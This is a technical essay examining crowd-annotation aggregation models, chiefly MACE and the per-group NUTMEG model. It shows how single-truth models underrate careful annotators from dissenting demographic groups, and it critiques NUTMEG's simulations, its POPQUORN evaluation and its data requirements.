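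- Annotators who aren't spamming give their own group's true label, and they spam equally often on every kind of item.
- Each annotator labels enough items for luck to average out and for the priors to matter little.

Take a member of the smaller group whose true competence is θ. On the items where the groups agree, this person matches the consensus with probability (1 + θ)/2, like anyone else. On the items where the groups differ, an honest answer is a mismatch, so they match the consensus only when they spam and happen to hit it, with probability (1 − θ)/2. Their overall rate of agreement is

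(1 − d)(1 + θ)/2 + d(1 − θ)/2 = (1 + θ(1 − 2d))/2

MACE interprets an agreement rate of (1 + x)/2 as a competence of x. So the annotator appears to have a competence of

**θ(1 − 2d)**

For someone who never spams (θ = 1), this gives:

| Disagreement rate, d | Agreement with the consensus | Apparent competence | How much one vote multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.8 | 9 |
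| 0.2 | 80% | 0.6 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 1 |

At a disagreement rate of 0.2, a perfectly careful member of the smaller group gets the same score as a member of the larger group who labels 40% of the items at random. The penalty is twice the disagreement rate because the model assumes that half of all spam labels match the consensus by chance, so it infers two spam labels for each disagreement.

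Above 0.5 the formula turns negative, but MACE's score can't go below zero, so the group's votes have no effect on the estimated labels. Dawid-Skene has no such floor. Passonneau and Carpenter note that an annotator who always gives the wrong one of two labels is as informative as one who is always right, since the model can reverse the answers. If a group differed from the consensus on most items, Dawid-Skene could therefore count its "offensive" votes as evidence for "not offensive".

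MACE's fitted ξ can change these figures. Suppose d is 0.2 and all the disagreement runs one way, with older annotators calling comments offensive that the consensus treats as harmless. MACE can fit this as a habit of choosing "offensive" when spamming. If ξ can take any value, a careful older annotator's apparent competence is 1 minus the share of consensus-harmless comments that they call offensive. When half of all comments are harmless by consensus, that share is 40% and the apparent competence is still 0.6. When 80% are harmless, the share is a quarter and the competence rises to 0.75, and when only 40% are harmless, it falls to 0.5. Since the prior pulls ξ towards an even spread, the real estimate would probably lie between these figures and 0.6.

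The fitted habit also determines which of the older annotators' votes lose weight. In the half-and-half case, an "offensive" vote from them multiplies the odds by only 2.5, while a "not offensive" vote is decisive. The model would therefore discount their "offensive" votes on the grandma comment.

### From a low score to lost influence and lost work

A low score first affects the labels, by reducing the weight of the annotator's votes. Suppose younger people supply most of the labels in a project, and a comment divides the age groups: three older people label it "offensive" and two younger people label it "not offensive". Everyone has a true competence of 0.9, and d is 0.2. With an even ξ, the older annotators appear to have a competence of 0.54, so each of their votes multiplies the odds of the chosen label by about 3.3, and the three together by about 37. Each younger annotator's vote multiplies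 the odds by 19, and the two together by 361. MACE therefore gives "not offensive" a probability of 91%, despite the majority for "offensive".

Majority vote would have kept the older annotators' label here. A single-truth model can leave a smaller group with even less influence than majority vote does, because it can overrule the group on items where its members happen to outnumber the others. Each label that flips this way also slightly lowers the older annotators' estimated competence in the next round. The process stops once the consensus matches the younger group's view on every item, which is the situation the formula describes.

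In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, Dawid-Skene and MACE both recovered a minority's labels less accurately as the disagreement rate rose, but stayed accurate for the majority. The bias can favour stricter labels. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation* reports that Dawid-Skene treated legitimate disagreement over the less common label as incompetence and concentrated its probability on "unsafe".

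More elaborate single-truth models reduce the problem at best. GLAD, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe, adds a difficulty score for each item. It could rate a divisive comment as hard, so that dissent lowers an annotator's score less, but it would still treat the dissent as a failure to find the answer. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) adds a classifier that reads the items, and grades annotators partly by how well their labels fit the classifier's predictions. The paper's experiments train this classifier on majority-vote labels, so the majority's view enters the grade twice.

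Projects can also use the scores to decide who stays. Hovy and colleagues ask whether θ could help to identify trustworthy people "to invite them for future tasks, and block untrustworthy ones". If the cut-off were 0.5, a member of the larger group would pass with a true competence above 0.5. At a disagreement rate of 0.2, a member of the smaller, dissenting group would need more than 0.83, and at 0.25 even someone who never spams would fail. If a project refuses to pay for low-scoring work, or stops inviting the people who did it, careful annotators lose income for holding their group's opinion.

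Researchers use MACE to exclude annotators with low competence scores. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of Pei and Jurgens, who applied a competence threshold when building the POPQUORN dataset, and finds that such filters often remove people who disagree instead of spammers. If the filter removed some sincere dissenters from POPQUORN, the remaining ratings could make demographic groups look more alike than they are.

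Known answers help on factual tasks but don't solve the problem on subjective ones. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset about what can be heard and seen in video clips, fixes the labels of a trusted subset of items so that Dawid-Skene scores annotators partly against those labels. MACE has a similar option. Trusted labels can settle whether a clip contains a barking dog. For offensive or unsafe language, somebody has to choose whose answers to trust, and the annotators' scores depend on that choice. In DICES-350, the experts were often stricter than the majority of raters, so fixing the labels to the experts' answers would make many ordinary raters look incompetent.

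## How does a model with one label per group work?

MACE compares every annotator with one consensus label, so a careful member of a dissenting group gets a low score. In NUTMEG, Ivey and colleagues kept most of MACE but gave each item a separate true label for each group of annotators. The model scores each annotator against their own group's label.

### The model

As in MACE, each annotator has a competence, θ, which is the probability that their spam switch, S, is off for a given item. When the switch is on, they answer from their personal spam habit, ξ. NUTMEG changes two things:

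1. Each item has a true label, T, for each group. The comment about somebody's grandma has one T for people in their twenties and another for people in their seventies. Before seeing any answers, the model treats every label as equally likely for every group.
2. If the switch is off, the annotator gives their own group's true label.

The model infers separate true labels for each group but still estimates θ and ξ for each annotator, so it has no competence parameter for a group as a whole. Two people in their seventies can have competences of 0.9 and 0.2, and the model measures both against the label it infers for people in their seventies.

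Let i stand for an item, j for an annotator, k for a group and A for the answers people gave. The likelihood, which is the probability of all the answers given everyone's θ and ξ, is then

P(A; θ, ξ) = Σ over T and S of [ ∏ᵢ ∏ₖ P(Tᵢₖ) × ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ P(Sᵢⱼ; θⱼ) × P(Aᵢⱼ | Sᵢⱼ, Tᵢₖ; ξⱼ) ]

In the last term, k is the group that annotator j belongs to. The first part of the formula covers the true labels, and the rest covers the switches and the answers. The sum runs over every possible combination of true labels and switches, because nobody observes either. Ivey and colleagues' preprint brackets the formula in a way that seems to count each annotator once per group, so the published version is the one to follow.

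For a single answer, the formula means that an annotator gives their group's true label with probability θ + (1 − θ)ξ and each other label with probability (1 − θ)ξ, where ξ is the share of the annotator's spam answers that use that label.

The priors on θ and ξ have the same form as in MACE. Ivey and colleagues keep the Beta parameters at 0.5 but give no value for the Dirichlet ones. Users can change the priors if they know more about their annotators.

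Ivey and colleagues fit the model with variational Bayes, as Hovy and colleagues did. Like EM, the method alternates between two steps. It first uses the current θ and ξ to calculate how probable each label is for each item and group, and how likely each answer is to be spam. An answer that differs from the group's true label must be spam. An answer that matches still has about a 5% chance of being spam if the annotator's competence is 0.9 and there are two labels. The method then adds up each annotator's expected honest and spam answers and uses the totals to update θ and ξ.

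Variational Bayes keeps a range of plausible values for θ, rather than the single best value that ordinary EM would keep. The prior adds half an answer to the count of honest answers and half to the count of the others, so if 46 of someone's 50 answers look honest, the average of the range is 46.5/51, or 0.91. To guard against a poor starting guess, the MACE software by default makes ten random starts and runs 50 rounds from each.

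NUTMEG's software returns a label for each item and group, the probabilities behind that label, and each annotator's competence. It stores the competences under the name "spamming", so users could easily mistake a high competence for a high rate of spamming.

### The grandma comment again

Suppose all five annotators of the grandma comment have a competence of 0.9 and, when they spam, choose each of the two labels half the time. Each answer then multiplies the odds of the chosen label by 19.

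| Annotators | Answers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | 3 "not offensive", 2 "offensive" | 19³ / 19² | "not offensive", 19 to 1 |
| In their twenties | 3 "not offensive" | 19³ | "not offensive", 6,859 to 1 |
| In their seventies | 2 "offensive" | 19² | "offensive", 361 to 1 |

The first row makes the single-truth model look better than it should, because it keeps the older annotators' competence at 0.9. With the score of 0.54 that MACE gave such annotators in the earlier example, the odds for "not offensive" would be about 612 to 1.

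Now suppose that one of the older annotators, Walter, has a competence of only 0.2. He gives his group's true label with probability 0.6 and the other one with probability 0.4, so his answer multiplies the odds by 1.5. His answer and that of Rose, the other older annotator, still give combined odds of 28.5 to 1 for "offensive". If Walter were the only person in his seventies to label the comment, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

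The older group's label is "offensive" whether the odds are 361 to 1, 28.5 to 1 or 1.5 to 1, so a dataset that keeps only the label omits a large difference in certainty. Projects can leave out the least certain labels. When Hovy and colleagues kept only the most certain 90% of labels from the variational version of MACE, accuracy rose from 93% to 96% on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. With group labels, the same filter would mostly remove the labels of smaller groups, which rarely reach high odds because they are based on fewer answers.

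### Nothing passes between the groups

If the groups are fixed in advance, NUTMEG's likelihood factors into a separate MACE likelihood for each group. Ivey and colleagues don't point this out, but it follows from their formula.

The answers of people in their seventies depend on that group's T and on the θ and ξ of the people who gave them. The answers of people in their twenties depend on a different T and on different people's θ and ξ. The model also draws the two groups' true labels independently. No term in the formula therefore involves both groups, and the sum becomes a product:

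P(all answers) = P(answers by people in their twenties) × P(answers by people in their seventies)

Each factor is MACE's likelihood, applied to one group's annotators. The factors share no unknowns, so the best fit for the whole model consists of the best fit for each group. The Beta and Dirichlet priors don't change this, because they apply to each annotator separately.

Running NUTMEG should therefore give the same labels and competences as sorting the data by group and running MACE on each part, apart from differences caused by the random starting guesses. This would be easy to check by deleting every answer by the younger annotators, which should leave the older group's results unchanged.

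Separate runs might even work slightly better. Suppose there are eight groups, and the fit for each group reaches its best solution from half of all starting guesses. A joint run would reach all eight best solutions only one time in 256, while separate runs let you keep the best result for each group.

NUTMEG is simpler than its description as a new Bayesian model suggests. It extends MACE by splitting the annotators into groups and filling in missing group labels. The split protects small groups, because a project could recruit another thousand people in their twenties without changing the older group's label.

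The drawback is that the model ignores useful evidence when the groups usually agree. Drawing each group's true label independently implies that two groups will differ on half of all items if there are two possible labels, and on four-fifths if there are five. Hardly any real pair of groups disagrees that often.

When Walter is the only older annotator, NUTMEG puts the probability that the older group's label is "offensive" at 60%. But if we knew that the groups differ on only a fifth of items, and that the younger group's label is almost certainly "not offensive", the odds of "offensive" for the older group would start at 1 to 4. Walter's answer would raise them to 1.5 to 4, a probability of 27%. Partial pooling, in which a group with few labels borrows information from the others, would allow this adjustment.

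Paun and colleagues call MACE an "unpooled" model because it estimates each annotator separately, with fixed priors, so its estimate for one annotator doesn't draw on its estimates for the others. They warn that unpooled models can overfit, which means fitting coincidences in the data rather than real patterns. NUTMEG also estimates each annotator separately, and it estimates separate labels for each group. Xu and Jurgens note that models that infer a hidden true label can perform poorly when labels are sparse. Splitting the annotators into groups leaves fewer labels for each estimate.

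### Who can vouch for Walter?

Splitting the annotators also makes competence harder to estimate, since only people in the same group can show whether someone is careless.

Suppose Rose and Walter are the only two annotators in their seventies, and each chooses the two labels equally often when spamming. The probability that they agree on an item is (1 + θ for Rose × θ for Walter)/2. If θ, their competence, is 0.9 for Rose and 0.2 for Walter, they would agree on 59% of items. They would agree just as often if those values were swapped, or if both had a competence of about 0.42, so their answers alone can't distinguish these cases. Adding answers from a third person in their seventies could. In a single-truth model, the younger annotators' answers could too, as long as the two age groups mostly agreed.

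When Walter is the only member of his group to label an item, the model learns even less. If he picks each answer equally often when spamming, either answer has a probability of one half whatever his competence is, so the item provides no evidence about his competence. Members of a small group would often be the only one from their group on an item. If a fifth of the annotators are in their seventies and five randomly chosen annotators label each comment, a member of that group would be the only one from it on about 41% of the comments they label.

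An uneven mix of labels can make this problem worse. Suppose people in their seventies find 80% of the comments harmless. Walter now labels with perfect care, but he is the only one from his group to label each comment. Because the model treats both true labels as equally likely, the only way it can fit his many "not offensive" answers is as a spam habit. They fit best with a competence of 0.4 or less. A prior that pulls ξ towards an even spread would reduce the error, and so would specifying how common each label is, which the MACE software allows. NUTMEG, as published, gives every label the same starting probability.

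### When nobody from a group labelled the item

In the same project, about a third of the comments would get no answer from anyone in their seventies. The formula leaves the older group's label for those comments where it started, at 50–50. NUTMEG can impute such labels, meaning that it fills them in from other items:

1. Estimate the item's label for each group that did answer.
2. Find the other items with the same estimated labels for those groups that the missing group did label.
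3. Average the missing group's probabilities over those items.

Suppose the younger annotators' label for a new comment is "not offensive", and no older annotator saw it. Four other comments in the data have the same label from the younger group and also have some answers from the older group. The older group's probabilities of "offensive" for these four are 0.95, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. Their average is 0.30, so the new comment gets a 30% probability of being offensive to people in their seventies.

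This step carries information from one group to another, but very crudely, because it doesn't use the text. If only the younger group labelled a comment, and called it "not offensive", the comment gets the same 30% probability of being offensive to the older group whether it is about grandmothers or football. If a project then keeps only the more probable label, all these comments become "not offensive" for the older group too. The imputed labels would show perfect agreement between the groups on these comments, even though nobody in the older group labelled them.

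Ivey and colleagues say that the procedure assumes the groups' observed labels are independent. They admit that this is often false, but say it lets them use more items. They probably mean only that the procedure can match comments on one group's label and ignore the remaining groups. If the labels were fully independent, matching on one group's label would not help estimate another's. Suppose an item has labels from Black annotators but none from Asian annotators. The procedure looks for comments that have the same label from Black annotators and some labels from Asian annotators, and ignores White annotators' labels. Requiring a match on every group would leave far fewer comments to average.

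The procedure also assumes that the comments a group labelled resemble the ones it didn't. Random assignment should ensure this, at least in a large dataset. But if annotators can skip items and older people skip the nastiest comments, their average will come from milder ones, and the imputed labels will be too lenient. Ivey and colleagues did not impute labels in their experiment with real data, to avoid adding noise.

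### One label for a whole group

NUTMEG assumes that everyone in a group would give the same answer if they tried. When that is false, it still underestimates the competence of dissenters within the group. Suppose conservatives supply most of the labels from people in their seventies, and liberals of that age disagree with them on a fifth of the items. NUTMEG would treat the conservatives' answers as the view of the whole age group, and would estimate a perfectly careful liberal's competence at about 0.6.

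The same assumption, that the group is united, makes the odds of 6,859 to 1 in the worked example look far too impressive. Suppose 60% of people in their twenties find the grandma comment harmless and 40% find it offensive. Three of them picked at random, all labelling carefully, would still give the same answer 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). So three matching answers are weak evidence that the group is united.

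Members of a group probably disagree more on some topics than on others. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on slurs that communities have reclaimed, argues that comparing a group's members with outsiders hides differences among the members. It hypothesises that members of the same community will often disagree about whether a text containing a slur is hate speech. If they do, a single label per community would misrepresent the views of many members.

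A project can keep this variation instead. Gupta and colleagues describe two ways to prepare training labels. One combines each group's answers into a single label, as NUTMEG does. The other keeps several answers from the same group, which would include Walter's careless clicks.

Group labels have some recent support, though. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) found that information about annotators' demographics improved predictions more clearly for groups and for the whole population than for individuals.

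### Labels without an order

NUTMEG treats labels as unordered (nominal) categories. If the group's label is 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, an answer of 4 counts against the annotator as much as an answer of 1. Someone who always rates comments one point higher than their group never matches its label, so their estimated competence would be close to zero even though their ratings are consistent. Unlike a single competence score, a Dawid-Skene confusion matrix could capture this pattern.

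Ivey and colleagues avoided most of this problem by reducing the POPQUORN ratings to two labels, one for ratings of 1 and 2 and the other for ratings of 3 and above. The annotator who is one point stricter now disagrees with the group only on items that the group rates 2. But the cutoff also affects which differences between groups show up in the labels. If older people typically rate a comment 3 and younger people rate it 2, the groups get different labels, but they would get the same label if the cutoff were 4. With the cutoff at 3, groups that rate a comment 3 and 5 get the same label, although their ratings are twice as far apart. The disagreement rate, d, therefore depends partly on the cutoff the researchers choose. Ivey and colleagues suggest that a future version could take the order of the labels into account.

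### One group per annotator

Every annotator must belong to exactly one group, but each person has an age, a gender, a race and a level of education. One solution is to make a group for each combination. Two genders, five age bands, four races and three levels of education would give 120 groups, and the 262 people who rated offensiveness in POPQUORN would average about two per group, too few to tell a careless member from a careful one. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), a study of language models prompted to judge texts from the standpoint of a demographic group, combines at most two attributes because larger combinations leave too little data for each group.

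Ivey and colleagues instead ran NUTMEG separately for gender, age, race and education. This keeps the groups larger but gives each annotator four competence scores, which can differ a lot.

Suppose Joan, a White woman, labels every comment carefully and always gives the answer that women in the project typically give. Men and women disagree on 30% of the comments. When the model is run by gender, Joan matches her group's label every time, and her estimated competence is close to 1. When it is run by race, her group is White annotators, most of whom are men, so the group's label follows the men's view. Joan matches it on only 70% of the comments, which gives her a competence of about 0.4 (twice 0.7, minus 1). With a cut-off of 0.5, the project would keep her after the run by gender but drop her after the run by race, although her answers are the same in both.

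Competence in NUTMEG therefore measures how well a person's answers fit a label that depends partly on the researchers' choice of groups, so it is not a fixed trait of the person. Chew and colleagues faced a similar choice when they studied what causes labelling errors. They judged labels against the consensus in one analysis and by whether the annotator later stood by them in another. Joan could do perfectly by the second standard even if she did badly by the first.

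Before dropping anyone, a project could at least compare the scores from all the runs. Someone who clicks at random should score near zero however the researchers group the annotators, given enough labels from other members of each group. Joan's high score in the run that grouped annotators by gender would show that she is not clicking at random.

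## Does the per-group model work in tests?

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated annotators, whose true opinions they had set, and on real ratings from POPQUORN. In the simulation, NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels. On the real data, a language model trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted politeness ratings better than rival models did for most ways of grouping people, and predicted offensiveness ratings about as well. But the rival models also differed in design, so the gain may not come from better labels.

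### The simulation

Each simulated dataset had 150 annotators, split at random into a majority of about 80% and a minority of about 20%, and 500 items with two possible labels. On a chosen share of the items, the disagreement rate d, the two groups had opposite true labels. Each annotator had a personal spam rate. When spamming, they picked a label at random, and otherwise they gave their own group's true label. Every item got five labels, which works out at 16.67 per annotator. (The paper also says that each annotator labelled more than 20 items, which can't be right.)

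Ivey and colleagues varied d from 0 to 1 and the average spam rate from 0 to 0.25. They compared NUTMEG with majority vote, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two related single-truth models, Learning from Crowds and Bayesian Classifier Combination. The other five methods all recovered the majority's labels well but made more errors on the minority's labels as d rose. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups. Its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as the spam rate rose from 0 to 0.25.

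The competing methods give both groups the same label, so they must be wrong for one group whenever the groups disagree. If the groups disagree on a share d of the items, a method that always finds the majority's label gets the minority's label right on a share 1 − d, which is 80% when d is 0.2 and 0% when d is 1.

NUTMEG splits the data by group, and it was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because some items had few minority labels or, in about a third of cases, none. In a related simulation with d at 0.2 and 10% spam, NUTMEG recovered 85% of the labels for a minority of this size, whereas copying the majority's true labels would have recovered 80%.

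Ivey and colleagues conclude that NUTMEG is suitable even when divisive items are fairly rare, but that seems doubtful for small groups. If NUTMEG's accuracy stayed near 85% at lower disagreement rates, an accurate consensus label would be right for the minority more often whenever the groups differed on fewer than 15% of items.

The simulated annotators also behave as NUTMEG assumes. Everyone in a group shares one opinion, the model is given each annotator's group, and spammers answer at random. Fleisig and colleagues, however, found that detectable real spammers tend to repeat one answer. So the simulation shows that the fitting method works when the assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in real data.

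### Did the competence scores become fairer?

Averaged over all runs, NUTMEG's competence estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. This is a large improvement, but the correlation doesn't directly measure the unfairness that group labels are meant to fix.

A correlation measures whether the estimates rise and fall with the true values, not whether they are too low. Suppose d is 0.2 and three members of the minority have true competences of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. MACE would estimate these at about 0.6, 0.48 and 0.3, by the formula θ(1 − 2d). The correlation within this group is perfect, although every estimate is 40% too low.

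Ivey and colleagues report that the correlations did not differ significantly between majority and minority members. They take this to illustrate how a single-truth model can make good annotators look bad. It doesn't, because uniformly lowering minority members' competence estimates would not change the correlation within the minority.

A correlation calculated over both groups together would fall, since a careful minority member could score below a sloppier majority member. This may partly explain MACE's 0.58. A better check would be to subtract true competence from estimated competence, both of which are available in a simulation, and average the difference for each group.

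### Disagreement that isn't there

Counting the items on which NUTMEG's labels differ between groups also gives an estimate of d. In the simulation, this estimate was too high when the true rate was very low and too low when it was very high, and spam made both errors worse. Ivey and colleagues suggest that stray labels matter more at the extremes, where even one unexpected answer can pull the estimate away from 0 or 1.

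A short calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose there are two possible labels and the model gets exactly one group's label wrong on a share e of the items, whether or not the groups really disagree. Each such mistake turns an agreement into an apparent disagreement, or the reverse. The estimated rate is therefore

d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = d + e(1 − 2d)

If e is 0.1, a true rate of 0 appears as 0.1, 0.2 as 0.26, 0.8 as 0.74 and 1 as 0.9, and only a rate of 0.5 is unchanged.

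The error at the low end matters most in practice, because real groups probably agree on most items. Two groups with identical opinions would appear to disagree on a tenth of the items. To test whether men and women really differ, a project could run NUTMEG on those groups, then run it again with the annotators shuffled into random groups of the same sizes. Only disagreement beyond the level found in the random groups would be evidence of a difference.

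### The test on real ratings

For real data, Ivey and colleagues used the offensiveness and politeness ratings in POPQUORN, reduced to two labels with the cutoff at 3. They left out groups that supplied 5% of the labels or less. Nobody knows the true opinion of, say, women about a particular email, so they couldn't check NUTMEG's labels directly. They tested instead whether the labels were good material for training another model:

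1. They ran NUTMEG on the training data four times, grouping the annotators by age, gender, race and education in turn.
2. They trained ModernBERT, a fairly small language model with 149 million parameters, to predict the group labels from the text. It had a shared part that read the text and a separate output for each group.
3. They compared its predicted probabilities for each group with the labels that members of that group had given in the test data. None of the test annotators had contributed to the training data.

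To measure the gap between prediction and labels, they used Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Let P be the distribution of the group's labels, Q the model's prediction and M the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the possible labels. With logarithms to base 2, JSD is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they have nothing in common. If three of four women call an email polite and the model predicts 60%, the JSD is about 0.02. If the model predicts 95%, it is about 0.06.

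The tests compared the per-group model with three others. Two of these had a single output and learned from consensus labels, made by majority vote or by MACE. The third learned from the raw labels and had a separate output for every annotator. Its prediction for women was the average of the outputs for the women in the training data.

On politeness, the model trained on NUTMEG's labels had a significantly lower JSD than all three other models when annotators were grouped by age, education or gender, but not when they were grouped by race. Ivey and colleagues reported better performance "on all subpopulations" in the preprint, then added the exception for race in the published version. On offensiveness, the four models did not differ significantly.

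The size of the politeness gain is hard to judge, because the scores appear only as bars in a chart. The paper gives a threshold of p < 0.05 without naming the statistical test. It also doesn't report repeated training runs, which would show how much the scores vary by chance.

### What produced the gain on politeness?

Ivey and colleagues credit NUTMEG with removing noise while keeping real differences between groups. But each comparison changed more than the labels.

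| Training labels | Outputs | Can predictions differ by group? | In the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | one | no | yes |
| MACE | one | no | yes |
| Raw labels | one per annotator | yes, by averaging | yes |
| NUTMEG | one per group | yes | yes |
| Majority vote within each group | one per group | yes | no |
| NUTMEG with randomly shuffled groups | one per group | yes | no |

The two consensus models had to give men and women the same prediction for every email, which would have put them at a disadvantage against any model with an output per group, however crude its labels. The raw-label model could give the two groups different predictions, but it had to learn hundreds of outputs, each from about 50 ratings.

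The most important missing control is to train the same ModernBERT design on majority-vote labels from each group. This would keep the group labels and drop only the competence estimates. If it did as well as NUTMEG, the Bayesian model would have added nothing on this task.

There is good reason to expect the two to be close, at least for age. Suppose an age band contains a tenth of the annotators and each email gets seven labels, about the average for politeness. Among the emails that the band labelled, 71% would have a label from only one of its members. NUTMEG's label is then that person's answer, as it was when Walter was the only older annotator. Most of the "denoised" labels for a group like this would therefore be raw labels. When several members labelled the same email, NUTMEG and a plain vote can differ only if those members disagree.

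It is also unclear whether real differences between men and women helped. Pei and Jurgens found that, on average, women rated the same email only 0.04 points less polite than men did, while Black annotators rated it 0.19 points more polite than Asian annotators did. If group differences caused the gain, it should have been easier to find for race than for gender, but the opposite happened. Group differences could still explain the gain if there were too few Black and Asian annotators to give reliable labels, or if men and women differ in opposite directions on different emails, which an average would hide.

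Another possibility is that several labels per email train a model better than one does, whatever the groups are. Suppose four annotators call an email polite and three don't. Majority vote labels it "polite", so the training data no longer shows that the vote was close. If NUTMEG infers "polite" for women and "not polite" for men, the shared part of the model gets one label of each kind and can learn that the email is borderline. Random groups would often preserve the same information, so the last row of the table, the control that Orlikowski and colleagues used in 2023, matters too.

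### A problem with the score

A wrong prediction can also get a better JSD than the correct one when a group has very few labels. Suppose 70% of people in their early forties would call an email polite, but only one of them rates it. The observed distribution is then either 100% or 0% polite. A model that correctly predicts 70% has an expected JSD of 0.266, while a model that predicts 82% has a lower (better) expected JSD of 0.258.

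The score therefore favours overconfident models when labels are scarce. Some software reports the square root of JSD, and with that version the best prediction in this example would be 100%. Models trained on a single label per email or per group tend to be more confident than an average over many annotators' outputs. The score's bias towards overconfident models could therefore explain part of the advantage that Ivey and colleagues found for combining labels over using raw ones.

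The test labels also contain spam. If everyone in a group thinks an email is polite but a tenth of the group's labels are careless clicks on "not polite", a model scores best by predicting that 90% of the labels will be "polite". So the test measures how well a model predicts the labels a group's members will give, which is a reasonable goal but different from recovering what the group thinks.

### Why was there no gain on offensiveness?

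Ivey and colleagues interpret this result as a sign that the groups did not differ systematically. They read through the comments and found many that were ambiguous or depended on personal taste. For example, "I'd almost forgotten that one. What a gem!" could be sincere or sarcastic. A compliment containing a swear word offends only people who mind swearing, and age, gender, race and education may not predict who does. They conclude that NUTMEG will help most where there is already reason to expect group differences, and add that it did no harm here.

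This explanation is plausible. In other datasets, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found comments that divided annotators in ways no grouping of the available annotators could explain. But the explanation is hard to reconcile with the original analysis of the same ratings, in which Jurgens, who co-wrote both papers, found differences by age and race. Maurer and colleagues later found no clear effect of any single attribute after accounting for how strict each annotator was, which fits the NUTMEG result better.

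In contrast, a more recent reanalysis, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026), took 1,000 POPQUORN ratings for each task and found that offensiveness ratings differed by gender, age and education. Men's ratings averaged 1.77 and women's 1.58. Older annotators were stricter on average in the full data, but younger annotators were stricter on some comments. For example, two people aged 18 to 24 gave "Still not as scary as autism." the highest rating, while most annotators aged 45 and over gave it the lowest. This may be an example of opposite differences cancelling out.

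It may also be chance, since only one or two people in each age band rated that comment. Mehrotra and colleagues' tests don't adjust for which comments each group received, or for how many ratings one strict person can supply, so they are weak evidence against the conclusion that the groups agree.

A simpler explanation is the cutoff of 3. Offensiveness ratings averaged 1.6 to 1.8, so far below the cutoff that most become "not offensive" labels whoever gives them. Politeness ratings averaged 2.8 for the original emails and 3.6 for the versions participants had rewritten, close enough to the cutoff that a small difference between groups can change the label. Repeating the offensiveness test with a cutoff of 2 would show whether the original cutoff hid differences between the groups.

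### Had MACE already filtered the data?

The MACE filter that Fleisig and colleagues mention could have removed sincere dissenters before NUTMEG was applied to the ratings. However, the POPQUORN paper reports this kind of filtering only in a pilot of the offensiveness task, where Pei and Jurgens removed one of eight participants, whose competence was below 0.1. They report no such step for the 262 people in the main offensiveness study or the 506 who rated politeness, and describe their approach as "minimal filtering". Ivey and colleagues say they replicated the original preprocessing, which on this account would not have included a MACE filter on the full data.

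Even if it had, a threshold of 0.1 would have kept nearly all careful dissenters. By the same formula as before, someone who never spams falls below 0.1 only if their group disagrees with the consensus on more than 45% of items. Earlier filtering therefore probably doesn't explain the lack of gain on offensiveness.

### A test that could settle it

NUTMEG's developers ran all of these tests. In a 2026 survey, Xu and Jurgens described the model as an extension of single-truth methods to demographic groups. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos counted it among several methods that improve on standard agreement measures but are harder to explain and less intuitive, and proposed their own measure instead. Neither description adds evidence about how well the model works.

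DICES-350 would allow a more direct test of the group labels, with real people and no language model in between. Because the same raters judged all 350 conversations, each large group's majority answer could serve as a reference label. A researcher could then hide all but five labels per conversation and test which method best recovers the reference labels from those five: NUTMEG, a majority vote within each group, or a single consensus label for everyone. To keep the test fair, the reference labels should come from raters whose answers are not given to the methods.

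## How many labels does each group need?

Giving each group its own label leaves fewer answers behind every label. Suppose a tenth of a project's annotators are in their seventies, and each comment goes to five annotators chosen at random. Each of the five has a 90% chance of belonging to another age group, so 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the comments get no answer from anyone in their seventies. Larger groups miss fewer comments:

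| Group's share of annotators | No label from the group | Exactly one | Two or more | Labels per item needed to reach 95% of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 33% | 8% | 29 |
| 20% | 33% | 41% | 26% | 14 |
| 30% | 17% | 36% | 47% | 9 |

For the 10% group, only 8% of comments have a second label from the group to check the first one against.

### Combining attributes

Groups that combine attributes are much smaller. Suppose half of the annotators are women, a fifth are over 60 and a tenth are Black, and these attributes are unrelated. Black women over 60 then make up 1% of the annotators. With five labels per item, 95% of items get no label from this group, and it would take 299 labels per item for 95% of items to get at least one.

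Even large rating projects can have very few raters from some groups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* analysed about 101,000 ratings by 252 people, of whom ten were Indigenous and one was nonbinary. To protect anonymity, the researchers merged four Middle Eastern or North African raters into an "other" category with one person who had chosen "other" and two who hadn't stated their race. Their model estimated that these seven people were 2.6 times as likely as White raters to withhold a "safe" rating, with a 96% chance that they were more likely to do so at all. But a label estimated for this merged group would not represent any real community.

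*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), a study of safety ratings for AI-generated images, measured how much members of each group agreed with each other relative to how much they agreed with outsiders. This relative agreement was low for groups defined by a single attribute and higher for groups that combined attributes. NUTMEG's assumption that a group has one opinion is therefore more plausible for these narrower groups, which also have the fewest labels.

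### A simulation of group size

Ivey and colleagues tested how much data a minority needs by repeating their simulation with the disagreement rate, d, fixed at 0.2 and the average spam rate at 0.1. They varied the minority's share of the 150 annotators and the number of labels per item. NUTMEG recovered these shares of the minority's true labels:

| Labels per item | 10% group | 20% group | 30% group |
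|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 15 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A 30% group reaches 92% accuracy with five labels per item, while a 10% group doesn't reach that accuracy even with 15. Ivey and colleagues advise projects to make sure each group labels enough items, since collecting more labels overall helps a small group only slowly.

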